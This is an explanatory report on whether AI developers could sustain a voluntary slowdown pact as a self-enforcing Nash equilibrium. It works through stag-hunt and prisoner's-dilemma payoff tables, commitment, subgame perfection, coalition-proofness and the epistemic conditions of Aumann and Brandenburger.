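# Self-enforcing agreements between AI developers: when a Nash equilibrium can stand in for an enforceable contract

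## What is a self-enforcing agreement, and why would AI developers need one?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep as long as it expects the others to keep it. No court or regulator enforces it. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1987) explains that no outsider decides whether a party broke the terms or how much the damage was worth, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. Each party therefore weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose once the other found out and ended the agreement. Economists have used this reasoning to explain many arrangements. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives examples ranging from merchant guilds to the World Trade Organization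 and the mafia.

Self-enforcing agreements have lately become relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because some of their leaders say they would like to go slower if their rivals did too. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that he too would prefer a slower pace, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh cite both remarks and ask why coordination is hard if each firm would rather slow down with the others, and what it would take to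 achieve it.

Hassabis gave his "I think so" in a different panel from the one he shared with Amodei, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei's worry about enforcement concerned China. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" the two of them could work that out. Perhaps they could reach an agreement, but something would still have to keep each company to it when breaking it looked profitable.

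### The two-developer game

We can state that problem exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that determines what each player gets from every combination of strategies. Here the players are two AI developers, A and B. Each can either restrain, which means holding its development to an agreed pace, or race, which means developing at full speed. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so a strategy in this game is a choice between those two actions.

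A player's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about. A developer's payoff would reflect revenue, prestige, and any fear its leaders have of a disaster. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns about its own example that if the numbers measured only money, a rational player might, out of concern for the other player, choose an action that earns less. When the payoffs include everything, the developers' concern about safety is already counted in the table, so it isn't a further reason to expect them to choose differently.

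In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both developers prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. A developer that races alone gets ahead but gives up some safety, and in this example it ends up slightly worse off than under joint restraint, with a payoff of 8. If both race, each gets 7. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets nothing.

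The numbers in the table come from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and Gary Charness reprints them in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Aumann's game was not about AI, and its actions were just called A and B. The objection in his title is a real one, but it concerns what a player can learn from hearing the other one promise, and it doesn't affect the table's arithmetic.

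A player's best reply is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B restrains, A gets 9 by restraining and 8 by racing, so A's best reply is to restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 7 by racing, so A's best reply is to race. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. To find the equilibria, go through the cells and ask in each whether either developer would gain by changing its own action while the other's stayed put:

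- Both restrain (9, 9). A developer that switched to racing would drop from 9 to 8. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium.
- A races, B restrains (8, 0). B would go from 0 to 7 by racing, and A would go from 8 to 9 by restraining. Both want to move.
- A restrains, B races (0, 8). The same, with the names exchanged.
- Both race (7, 7). A developer that switched to restraint would fall from 7 to 0. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium too.

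For readers who like symbols, write u(x, y) for a developer's payoff when it plays x and its rival plays y. Joint restraint is an equilibrium because u(restrain, restrain) ≥ u(race, restrain), that is, 9 ≥ 8. Joint racing is one because u(race, race) ≥ u(restrain, race), that is, 7 ≥ 0. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each developer picks its action at random with just the right odds. Nobody would draft an agreement to do that.)

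So the game has two equilibria, one better for both developers than the other, and the definition of an equilibrium does not determine which one they will reach. Game theorists call such games stag hunts, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a military version, in which two generals both think war undesirable and each prepares for peace as long as he thinks the other will. Each general gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. If only one attacks, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. These outcomes rank in the same order as those in the developers' table, so the game has the same two equilibria. A general who begins to suspect the other has good reason to arm, even if neither wanted anything the other had.

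### When racing alone pays better

Now suppose a developer racing alone gets 10 instead of 8, because it values the lead more or worries less about the danger.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 7, 7 |

If B restrains, A now gets 10 by racing and 9 by restraining. If B races, A gets 7 by racing and 0 by restraining. Each developer therefore does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Joint restraint is not a Nash equilibrium, since either developer would gain 1 by leaving it, and joint racing is the only equilibrium. Yet both developers would be better off under joint restraint, with 9 each instead of 7, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

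Joint restraint is an equilibrium as long as racing alone is worth no more to a developer than 9, the value of restraining together. Above 9, it is no longer an equilibrium if the game is played only once. Whether AI developers could hold each other to a slower pace without an enforcer therefore depends partly on which of these two games they are in. The type of game doesn't settle the question, because even when joint restraint is an equilibrium, so is joint racing, and players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma.

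Journalists have mostly called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote after Davos that the executives were trapped in one, and in the summer of 2026 Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios reasoned that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That reasoning fits both tables, because in each one joint restraint beats joint racing and a developer that holds back alone gets 0. The games differ in what a developer would want to do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back, which Axios's reasoning doesn't cover.

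The Davos remarks don't settle which table applies either. Hassabis said that he would advocate for a pause if everyone joined, which amounts to preferring 9 to 7. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely say the same, and would sign an enforceable version. In an essay quoted in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Anthropic later wrote that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This goes further than Hassabis's remark because it describes Anthropic's best reply to a pause by the others. Taken at face value, it places Anthropic in the first table, but a developer in the second table would also have every reason to say it.

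Fudenberg and Koh think developers' incentives change as the technology gets more dangerous. In their model, two firms push the technology forward, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. While that risk is small relative to the gains, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the two face a coordination problem.

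### Three things that can hold a promise

Suppose the two developers have promised each other to show restraint. The promise might hold because an outsider punishes whoever breaks it, because the developers have limited their own ability to break it, or because keeping it is already in each developer's interest.

Agreements ordinarily rely on an outside enforcer, such as a court. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. No company wants to be sued, but one that couldn't be would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its word.

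An enforcer works by changing payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a court fines any developer that races after promising not to. A fine of 2 cuts the lone racer's payoff from 10 to 8, which makes joint restraint an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because each developer gets 5 after the fine but would get 0 by restraining alone. Only a fine above 7 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If the penalty is too small, even developers with a court-enforced contract can be unsure whether the other will comply.

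AI developers can't count on a court to enforce an agreement between them. No court has the power to enforce one between the United States and China, which was Amodei's point. American companies do have courts, but those courts might strike the agreement down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Judges treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. A Lawfare article on safety collaboration named a coordinated pause among leading labs as one of the hard cases.

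In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They cited a public essay by Amodei calling for a coordinated slowdown and three rivals' approving public replies the same day. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They object to the alleged agreement, even though there is no apparent enforceable contract. A court might therefore forbid an agreement between developers even if they don't rely on a court to enforce it. Amodei had anticipated this problem and written that it would help if the government would at least "enable" talks on a coordinated slowdown.

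A commitment is a step that removes a player's option to break its word or leaves the player worse off for breaking it. Schelling described it as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they won't retreat. Schelling also imagined two countries that want to keep an island out of military use. If neither can trust the other's promise, they may have to make the island useless. An AI developer might similarly sell the chips it would need for racing, or make its pledge so publicly that breaking it would damage its reputation. In the second table, a loss of reputation worth 2 has the same effect as a fine of 2.

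How much one developer can achieve by committing alone depends on the game. In the first table, if A visibly gives up the ability to race, B's best reply is to restrain, and both get 9. If A does the same in the prisoner's dilemma, B races and gets 10, while A gets 0. Schelling worked through a game of the prisoner's dilemma type and concluded that when both sides must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. He also noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

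The remaining kind of promise holds because it describes an equilibrium, and the rest of this report is about agreements of this kind. Such an agreement changes no payoffs and removes no options, so both developers remain free to race. Schelling wrote that parties need a binding promise whenever an agreement "leaves any incentive to cheat". In the first table, an agreement to restrain leaves no such incentive, provided each developer expects the other to comply. In a game played once, the agreement can do no more than create that expectation.

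A self-enforcing agreement needs no outside enforcer, but it is fragile. Under Telser's definition, the developers must judge for themselves whether a breach has happened, and they may have different information. Racing is also an equilibrium in the same payoff table, so a developer that starts to doubt its rival has a sound reason to speed up. If it keeps to the agreed pace while its rival races, it gets 0 and has no outside authority to appeal to.

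## Why can an equilibrium hold an agreement together without an enforcer?

Suppose A and B agree on a plan, and each then decides alone what to do. Game theorists have two main arguments that both will carry out the plan only if it is a Nash equilibrium. One starts from the agreement itself, and the other, from John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis, starts from the properties a theory of rational play would need.

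### The argument from an agreement

Suppose each developer expects the other to follow the plan. If the plan is an equilibrium, neither can gain by departing from it alone, so this expectation gives each a good reason to comply, even without a court to enforce the plan. If the plan isn't an equilibrium, at least one developer can do better by departing, and it will, because nobody will punish it. The other can work this out beforehand, so it has no reason to rely on the plan either.

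A promise of joint restraint can therefore hold in the two-developer game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would race even if it fully trusted its rival to show restraint.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe this as a game played after negotiation, and ask what a non-binding agreement must be like for everyone to believe that everyone will act on it. According to the economist David Kreps, most game theorists justify Nash equilibrium in roughly this way. The historian of economics Giocoli (2004) reports in *Nash Equilibrium* that Kreps wasn't satisfied with this justification. The argument takes the agreement as given, without explaining how the players reached it or what they would do without one. It also covers only one player breaking the agreement at a time.

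### Nash's argument

Nash published most of his thesis in 1951 but left out the pages on how to interpret an equilibrium. In those pages, which Giocoli quotes, Nash asked what a rational prediction of play would be in a game played once. He wanted the prediction to be unique, and he wanted the players to be able to deduce and use it. He also required that a player who knew what to expect of the others should have no reason to "act out of conformity with the prediction".

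Van Damme (2002) reconstructs the indirect reasoning in *Strategic Equilibrium*. He supposes that a satisfactory theory exists and works out what it must recommend.

1. Suppose a theory of rational play names one strategy for each player, and every player knows the theory.
2. Each developer can then look up the other's strategy, and expects the other to follow it.
3. Nobody enforces the recommendations, so each developer does whatever is best for it given that expectation.
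4. If a developer's best action differed from the one the theory named, the theory would defeat itself, because people who knew it would stop following it.
5. So each named strategy must be a best reply to the others, which makes the recommendation a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-developer game, a theory that predicts A will race and B will restrain fails at step 4, because B would get 0 by following it and 7 by racing. A theory that predicts both will restrain passes, but so does one that predicts both will race, so the test doesn't give the unique prediction Nash asked for.

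Nash considered a game with several equilibria solvable only if they were interchangeable, meaning that A could play its part in one and B its part in another and the result would still be an equilibrium. In this game, that mix would have one developer restraining while the other raced, which is not an equilibrium, so by Nash's standard the game has no solution. Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, defend his theory but agree that in such games players can't reach a decision from the payoffs and logic alone and need something extra, such as a social norm.

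Suppose a vaguer theory allows either action, because restraint is best for a developer that expects restraint and racing is best for one that expects racing. Van Damme shows that such a theory can be consistent. But two developers could both follow it, guess differently, and leave one with a payoff of 0. Nash's argument leads to an equilibrium only when everyone has the same single plan in mind. An agreement can supply that plan, though Aumann argued in 1990 that in this game a promise to restrain gives the other side no information.

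Nash himself called this interpretation strongly "rationalistic and idealizing". In his other interpretation, members of large populations play the same game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies work best. The economist Jörgen Weibull explained this second interpretation at a 1994 Nobel seminar, recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). The players needn't understand the game or even be rational. It suits commuters choosing a route better than a handful of companies deciding, perhaps once, whether to slow down.

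### Threats nobody would carry out

Both arguments imply that a self-enforcing agreement must be an equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium is self-enforcing. Hillas and Kohlberg call the absence of a better alternative "at least a necessary condition", and Van Damme argues that not all Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. His example, similar to one Reinhard Selten gave in 1965, is easy to adapt to two developers.

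B has already slowed down. It asks A to do the same and threatens to race if A doesn't. A chooses first, and B sees the choice. The payoffs are van Damme's and differ from those in the earlier tables in that a race between the two is so dangerous that B would rather come second than join it.

| A's choice | B's response | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | None needed | 1 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 0 | 0 |
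| Races | Restrains | 3 | 1 |

Suppose A plans to restrain and B plans to race if A races. Given B's threat, A gets 1 by restraining and 0 by racing, so A has no reason to change its plan. B gets 3, the most it can get, and never has to carry out the threat. The plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But if A raced anyway, B would get 0 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it would hold back. A can foresee this, so it races and gets 3.

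Selten's remedy was a stricter kind of equilibrium. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some decision onward, provided it forms a complete game of its own. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach if they all follow those strategies. In a game like this one, we can find it by working backward. B would restrain if A raced, so A races. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out the pact.

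Reasoning backward from the last move can also support a pact. Suppose that in the original two-developer game, where joint restraint gives each developer 9, A chooses first and B sees A's choice. If A restrains, B prefers 9 to 8 and restrains too. If A races, B prefers 7 to 0 and races. A therefore expects 9 from restraining and 7 from racing, so it restrains. Joint racing is still the result of a Nash equilibrium in which B plans to race whatever A does. But under that plan B would race even if A restrained, and would get 8 instead of 9. Joint restraint is therefore the only subgame-perfect outcome. This depends on B seeing A's choice before making its own, and on A knowing that B will.

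Selten found a case in which people who accept the logic of backward reasoning don't act on it. Suppose B faces a series of newcomers, each deciding in turn whether to race. B's threat to fight is empty against the last newcomer, so that one races. B therefore gains nothing by fighting the second-to-last, so that one races too, and so on back to the first. Yet most of us would expect B to fight the first few to scare off the rest. Van Damme describes later models in which newcomers think there is a small chance that B prefers to fight. That gives B good reason to act as if it does while many newcomers are still to come. So a threat that is empty in a single encounter may be credible from a developer that has other rivals to deter.

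### Agreements that leave a party indifferent

Another weakness of the failed pact was that it gave B no reason to mean its threat. As long as A showed restraint, B got a payoff of 3 whether or not it meant the threat.

An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is its only best reply to the others' strategies, so that anyone who departs alone does worse. Joint restraint in the two-developer game is strict, because departing alone lowers a developer's payoff by 1. If the lone racer's payoff were 9 instead of 8, joint restraint would still be an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a developer that raced alone would neither gain nor lose.

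Such an agreement fails if a developer has any doubt that its rival will restrain. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability p that its rival will race. Restraining gives it 9(1 − p) on average, and racing gives it 9(1 − p) + 7p, so racing is better by 7p for any p above zero. With the original payoff of 8, restraining is better by 1 if the rival also restrains, so it remains the better choice when p is small.

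The payoffs are guesses, and they change over time. If the value of a lone lead starts at 8, a small rise does no harm, but if it starts at 9, any rise turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement without an enforcer is therefore safer when each party would lose something noticeable by breaking it.

Equilibria in which players choose at random are always weak. In the two-developer game's third equilibrium, each developer restrains with probability 7/8, and either action then gives it 7.875 on average. It randomizes only to keep the other developer indifferent, and van Damme asks why a player would want to do that. At the Nobel seminar, John Harsanyi called such equilibria "potentially unstable" for much the same reason. He had shown that we can nearly always reinterpret them as equilibria in which small private reasons settle each player's choice, and the probabilities describe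 the other players' uncertainty about that choice. This helps explain random play, but it doesn't give a player a reason to keep a promise to randomize.

### If both would leave

So far each developer has considered departing alone. The philosopher Mathias Risse objected in 2000 that a Nash equilibrium discourages only departures by one player, so two players who see through each other might leave it together. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) quotes his reasoning. One player thinks departing is reasonable if the other departs too. The second player, who would also gain if both departed, works this out and departs, since he knows that the first would depart if he did.

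In the two-developer game, joint restraint is already the best outcome for both developers, so Risse's reasoning gives them no reason to abandon it. That reasoning would instead upset the equilibrium in which both race. A pact to restrain is vulnerable to it only if both developers privately prefer some other outcome, as they might if public pressure had pushed them into the pact.

The usual reply is that A's decision to depart doesn't cause B to depart, so A should compare its own actions while holding B's fixed. For Hu and Kaneko, Nash's theory rests on each player regarding the other as an independent decision-maker. If B can watch A and respond, we should model the response as a later move in the game, as in the example with the threat.

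Frahm doesn't accept the reply, arguing that players who really know each other's strategies can't also choose independently. Fourny (2017) developed an equilibrium for players who predict each other correctly in every possible case, which drops Nash's assumption that one player can change strategy while the others keep theirs. No other outcome is better for one player than Fourny's equilibrium without being worse for another, and in our prisoner's dilemma it would have both developers restrain. The theory is coherent for perfect predictors, but companies that guard their plans from each other can't predict nearly that well. To use I-will-if-you-will reasoning, they need some way to find out what the other did.

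### When two of three leave the pact

Risse's point is harder to answer when players can talk, because they can then plan to deviate together without having to guess each other's intentions. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* argues that in real life people can almost always communicate, and nobody can stop groups from coordinating. For example, two of three developers might make a side deal.

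| Number racing | Each racer gets | Each restrainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 |
| One | 8 | 5 |
| Two | 10 | 0 |
| Three | 7 | – |

Joint restraint is a strict equilibrium, since a developer that races alone lowers its payoff from 9 to 8. But suppose that A and B can pool their chips and researchers and pull far ahead of C. If they race together while C restrains, each gets 10. Neither will then go back to restraint, because that would cut its payoff to 5. So A and B leave the pact together, even though neither would have left it alone.

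Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, concluded that when players can talk freely but can't bind themselves, an agreement must be a Nash equilibrium to enforce itself, but that this isn't sufficient. Under their stricter test, an agreement is coalition-proof if no group of players has a joint deviation that benefits all its members and is itself self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group inside it would then want to deviate in the same way. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied the idea to small groups of competing firms, among other cases.

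Aumann proposed a simpler test in 1959, under which an agreement fails if any group could benefit by leaving it together, whether or not the group's new arrangement would last. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a prisoner's dilemma to explain why this test is too strict. Both players would gain by moving together from the bad equilibrium to cooperation, but each would then cheat, so the move isn't a believable threat to the equilibrium. Joint racing is therefore coalition-proof in our prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two-developer game, where a joint move to restraint would hold once made.

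In the three-developer example, joint racing passes the test but joint restraint fails it. No developer gains by leaving the race on its own, and if two slowed down together, their payoffs would fall from 7 to 5. All three would gain by slowing down together, but A and B could then return to their side deal. Joint restraint is an equilibrium and is better for everyone than racing, but it is harder to maintain when the developers can talk freely.

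Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In one that Moreno and Wooders describe, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, player 3 pays players 1 and 2 a penny each; otherwise they each pay player 3 a penny. Suppose 1 and 2 choose heads and 3 chooses tails. Neither 1 nor 2 can gain by switching alone, but if both switch to tails, they win. Players 1 and 2 can also gain by switching together from any other Nash equilibrium of the game.

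The test is also of limited use to developers because it holds the outsiders' actions fixed, which means assuming that C keeps restraining while A and B race. If C found out in time, it would race too, since 7 is better than 0, and A and B would end up with 7 each instead of the 9 they gave up. Their side deal benefits them only if they can get far enough ahead before C notices.

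## What must developers believe about each other before they keep the agreement?

In the two-developer game, each developer does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, so an agreement to restrain holds only if each expects the other to restrain. Epistemic game theory studies what players must know or believe about each other for their choices to form an equilibrium. In this field, a player is rational if it picks the action with the highest average payoff given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

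### What rationality alone rules out

Suppose both developers are rational and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently identified the actions that remain possible under this assumption and called them rationalizable. The procedure for finding them first eliminates every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do. It then eliminates every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about the actions that remain, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to eliminate. Common belief in rationality allows exactly the actions that survive (Dekel and Siniscalchi, 2015, *Epistemic Game Theory*).

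In the prisoner's dilemma, a rational developer races whatever it expects the other to do. Suppose that only A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so that A would get 10 by racing alone but B would get only 8 by racing alone. A will still race whatever it believes about B. B would restrain if it expected A to restrain, but it can work out that A will race, so it races too. To work this out, B has to know A's payoffs and know that A is rational.

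In the original two-developer game, common knowledge of rationality eliminates neither racing nor restraint. A can race because it expects B to race, and it can explain B's racing by supposing that B expects A to race, and so on. The same kind of reasoning supports restraint. The two developers' expectations also needn't match. A may restrain because it is sure that both of them expect restraint, while B races because it is sure that both of them expect a race. A then gets 0 and B gets 8, even though neither doubts the other's rationality at any level. All four cells of the table are therefore compatible with common knowledge of rationality, so it doesn't predict which one will occur.

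### When each knows what the other will do

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what else the players need to know. They first observed that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This is because a rational player who knows the others' actions chooses a best reply to them, which is all that an equilibrium requires. By "know", they mean "assign probability 1 to".

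This doesn't require a player to know the others' payoffs, that the others are rational, or that they know what the player will do. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game, given here with the developers' actions in place of the original ones.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both developers race, and that each is certain the other will. Each is rational, because against a racer it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. But A isn't sure what B believes. A gives a probability of 1/2 to B being certain that A will race, and 1/2 to B thinking that A is as likely to restrain as to race. In the second case, B would average 1 by restraining and only 1/2 by racing, so racing would be irrational. Since A is certain that B will race, A thinks there is an even chance that B is irrational.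 B has the same doubts about A.

These doubts make no difference, because A's payoff depends on what B does, not on why. The two developers are in the worse equilibrium, where each gets 1 instead of 2. Both are rational, each correctly predicts what the other will do, and neither has a reason to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) concludes from a similar example that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for players to reach a Nash equilibrium.

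A developer that could see its rival holding back wouldn't need to understand the rival's motives. But when both must choose without seeing the other's choice, each has to rely on its belief about what the other will do.

### When each knows what the other expects

Game theorists call such an opinion a conjecture. It consists of the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions, such as A's belief that B is 95% likely to restrain. Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A applies when two players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures are mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows them but does not necessarily know that the other does. The conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium, with B's conjecture about A taking the place of A's strategy, and A's conjecture about B taking the place of B's.

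The proof is short.

1. Take any action that B thinks A might choose, meaning one to which B's conjecture gives a probability above zero.
2. B is certain that A is rational, certain of A's payoffs, and certain of A's conjecture about B.
3. B therefore can't give any probability to A choosing an action that isn't a best reply to A's conjecture. So the action in step 1 must be a best reply to A's conjecture.
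4. The same reasoning applies to any action that A thinks B might choose.
5. Each conjecture therefore gives weight only to best replies to the other conjecture, which is the definition of an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

As in Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, the probabilities describe each developer's uncertainty about the other.

In the two-developer game, the theorem's conditions rule out A being only 95% sure that B will restrain. With that conjecture A would restrain, because 95% is above the 7/8 at which a developer is indifferent. If B knows A's conjecture, payoffs and rationality, B can be certain that A will restrain, so B will restrain too. But if A knows the same things about B, A should also be certain that B will restrain. Only three pairs of conjectures meet the conditions: both developers are certain of restraint, both are certain of racing, or both give restraint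 a probability of exactly 7/8.

Real developers will always have some doubts, so they won't meet the conditions exactly. The agreement may hold anyway, since two developers will both restrain themselves if each is 95% sure the other will. The conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can also end up in one by accident.

The theorem is also about beliefs rather than actions, as Dekel and Siniscalchi emphasize. If each developer thinks the other will show restraint with probability 7/8, restraint and racing are both best replies, so one developer could show restraint while the other raced, even though every condition of the theorem held. This can't happen if each is certain the other will show restraint, because restraint is then the only best reply.

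### Why a third developer makes this harder

With three developers, C needs a belief about which combination of choices A and B will make. C may believe that their choices are correlated even if they choose separately, and this belief can change what C should do.

In the earlier three-developer example, C's best reply is to restrain if both A and B restrain, and to race otherwise. Suppose C thinks A and B are each 10% likely to race. If C thinks their choices are independent, it averages 8.19 by restraining and 8.35 by racing, so it should race. If it thinks they will either both race or both restrain, it averages 8.1 by restraining and 7.9 by racing, so it should restrain. To predict what C will do, we therefore need to know how it thinks A's and B's choices are related, as well as how likely it thinks each is to race.

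Aumann and Brandenburger use this kind of belief to show that Theorem A's conditions aren't enough for three players. In one example, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match, and Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, chooses west or east. If he chooses west, he gets 3 if the other two match and nothing if they don't. If he chooses east, he gets 2 either way. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. They then match half the time, so Matt would get 1.5 on average from west, and he chooses east.

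But suppose Matt thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Rowena and Colin will match, even though he thinks each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails. West is then worth 2.25 to him, so he chooses it. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose either side, and both expect Matt to choose west. The payoffs, everyone's rationality and everyone's conjectures are common knowledge. Any two players also agree about what the third is likely to do. Yet these beliefs aren't an equilibrium, because west isn't Matt's best reply if Rowena and Colin choose independently.

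The problem is that Rowena and Matt openly disagree. Whichever side she chooses, Rowena thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a match, and Matt thinks there is a 3/4 chance. Each knows the other's opinion, and neither changes their mind. This can't happen if the players have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about how likely an event is once their estimates are common knowledge.

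Theorem B, for three or more players, therefore assumes that the players have a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Their payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Under these conditions, the other players all have the same conjecture about any given player, each player treats the others' choices as independent, and the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

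Aumann and Brandenburger show that mutual knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough to guarantee an equilibrium, even with a common prior. In another version of the example, Rowena and Colin know which of three situations they are in, but Matt can only narrow it down to two. In the middle situation, everyone knows everyone's conjectures, but they don't all know that the others know them. Matt again thinks a match is 75% likely and chooses west, so the conjectures still aren't an equilibrium. Adding more situations can extend this knowledge to any finite number of levels without producing an equilibrium.

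Later research has clarified and partly relaxed these conditions. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that in games of complete information, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply common knowledge of rationality, even though they explicitly require only mutual knowledge of it.

Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaced the common prior with a weaker condition and also weakened the common-knowledge conditions. A common prior rules out every bet that all the players would gladly accept, including bets on someone's private beliefs, which nobody could settle. Barelli's condition rules out only those on verifiable events. It still excludes the example above, because Rowena and Matt would gladly bet against each other on whether there will be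 a match.

*Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Bach and Tsakas, 2014) weakens the conditions further by imposing them only on some pairs of players. The players don't even need mutual belief in rationality. In a pact among many developers, not every company would therefore have to understand every other.

We could also directly assume that the players agree about each other and treat the others' choices as independent. Aumann and Brandenburger note that mutual knowledge is then enough for any number of players, but they consider independence a dubious assumption. Dekel and Siniscalchi regard the results for three or more players as negative, because those results show how much we have to assume to get an equilibrium.

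### Do developers know how their rivals rate the risk?

Theorem A requires each developer to know the other's payoffs, and those depend partly on how likely each thinks a disaster is. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 to a developer if all goes well and 0 if there is a disaster. A developer that puts the risk at 20% values racing alone at 8, as in the two-developer game. One that puts it at 5% values it at 9.5, which gives it the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma if its other payoffs stay the same. Two companies with the same commercial interests could behave differently just because their leaders disagree about the risk.

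The theorem allows the developers to disagree about this risk. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a payoff as what a player expects to get, so two developers with different estimates of the risk have different payoffs. Each developer must know the other's payoffs.

Uncertainty about the other developer's risk estimate can be enough to prevent restraint. Suppose both developers put the risk at 20%, but B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A puts it at 5%. B can then be at most 80% sure that A will hold back. That is below the 7/8 B needs to hold back itself, so B races, even though both developers would have kept the agreement if they had trusted each other to keep it. Privately correcting B's mistake might not help, because if A thinks B still has doubts, A will expect B to race and will race too. This is why the theorem also requires each developer to know what the other expects.

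Public statements reveal more about a developer's payoffs than about what it expects others to do. For example, Anthropic's statement about slowing down if its rivals did doesn't reveal whether it expects them to. Its rivals would also need to be confident that it would act on its own estimate of the risk, even if investors pressed it to do otherwise.

With three or more developers, it also matters whether they have a common prior about the risk, because the same evidence could influence several of them at once. An alarming accident might lead both A and B to hold back, while a long quiet period might lead both to race. C's opinion about how dangerous the technology will be therefore affects how likely it thinks A and B are to make the same choice. If B disagrees with C about the danger, they may also disagree about what A will do, and then no single strategy for A fits both their beliefs.

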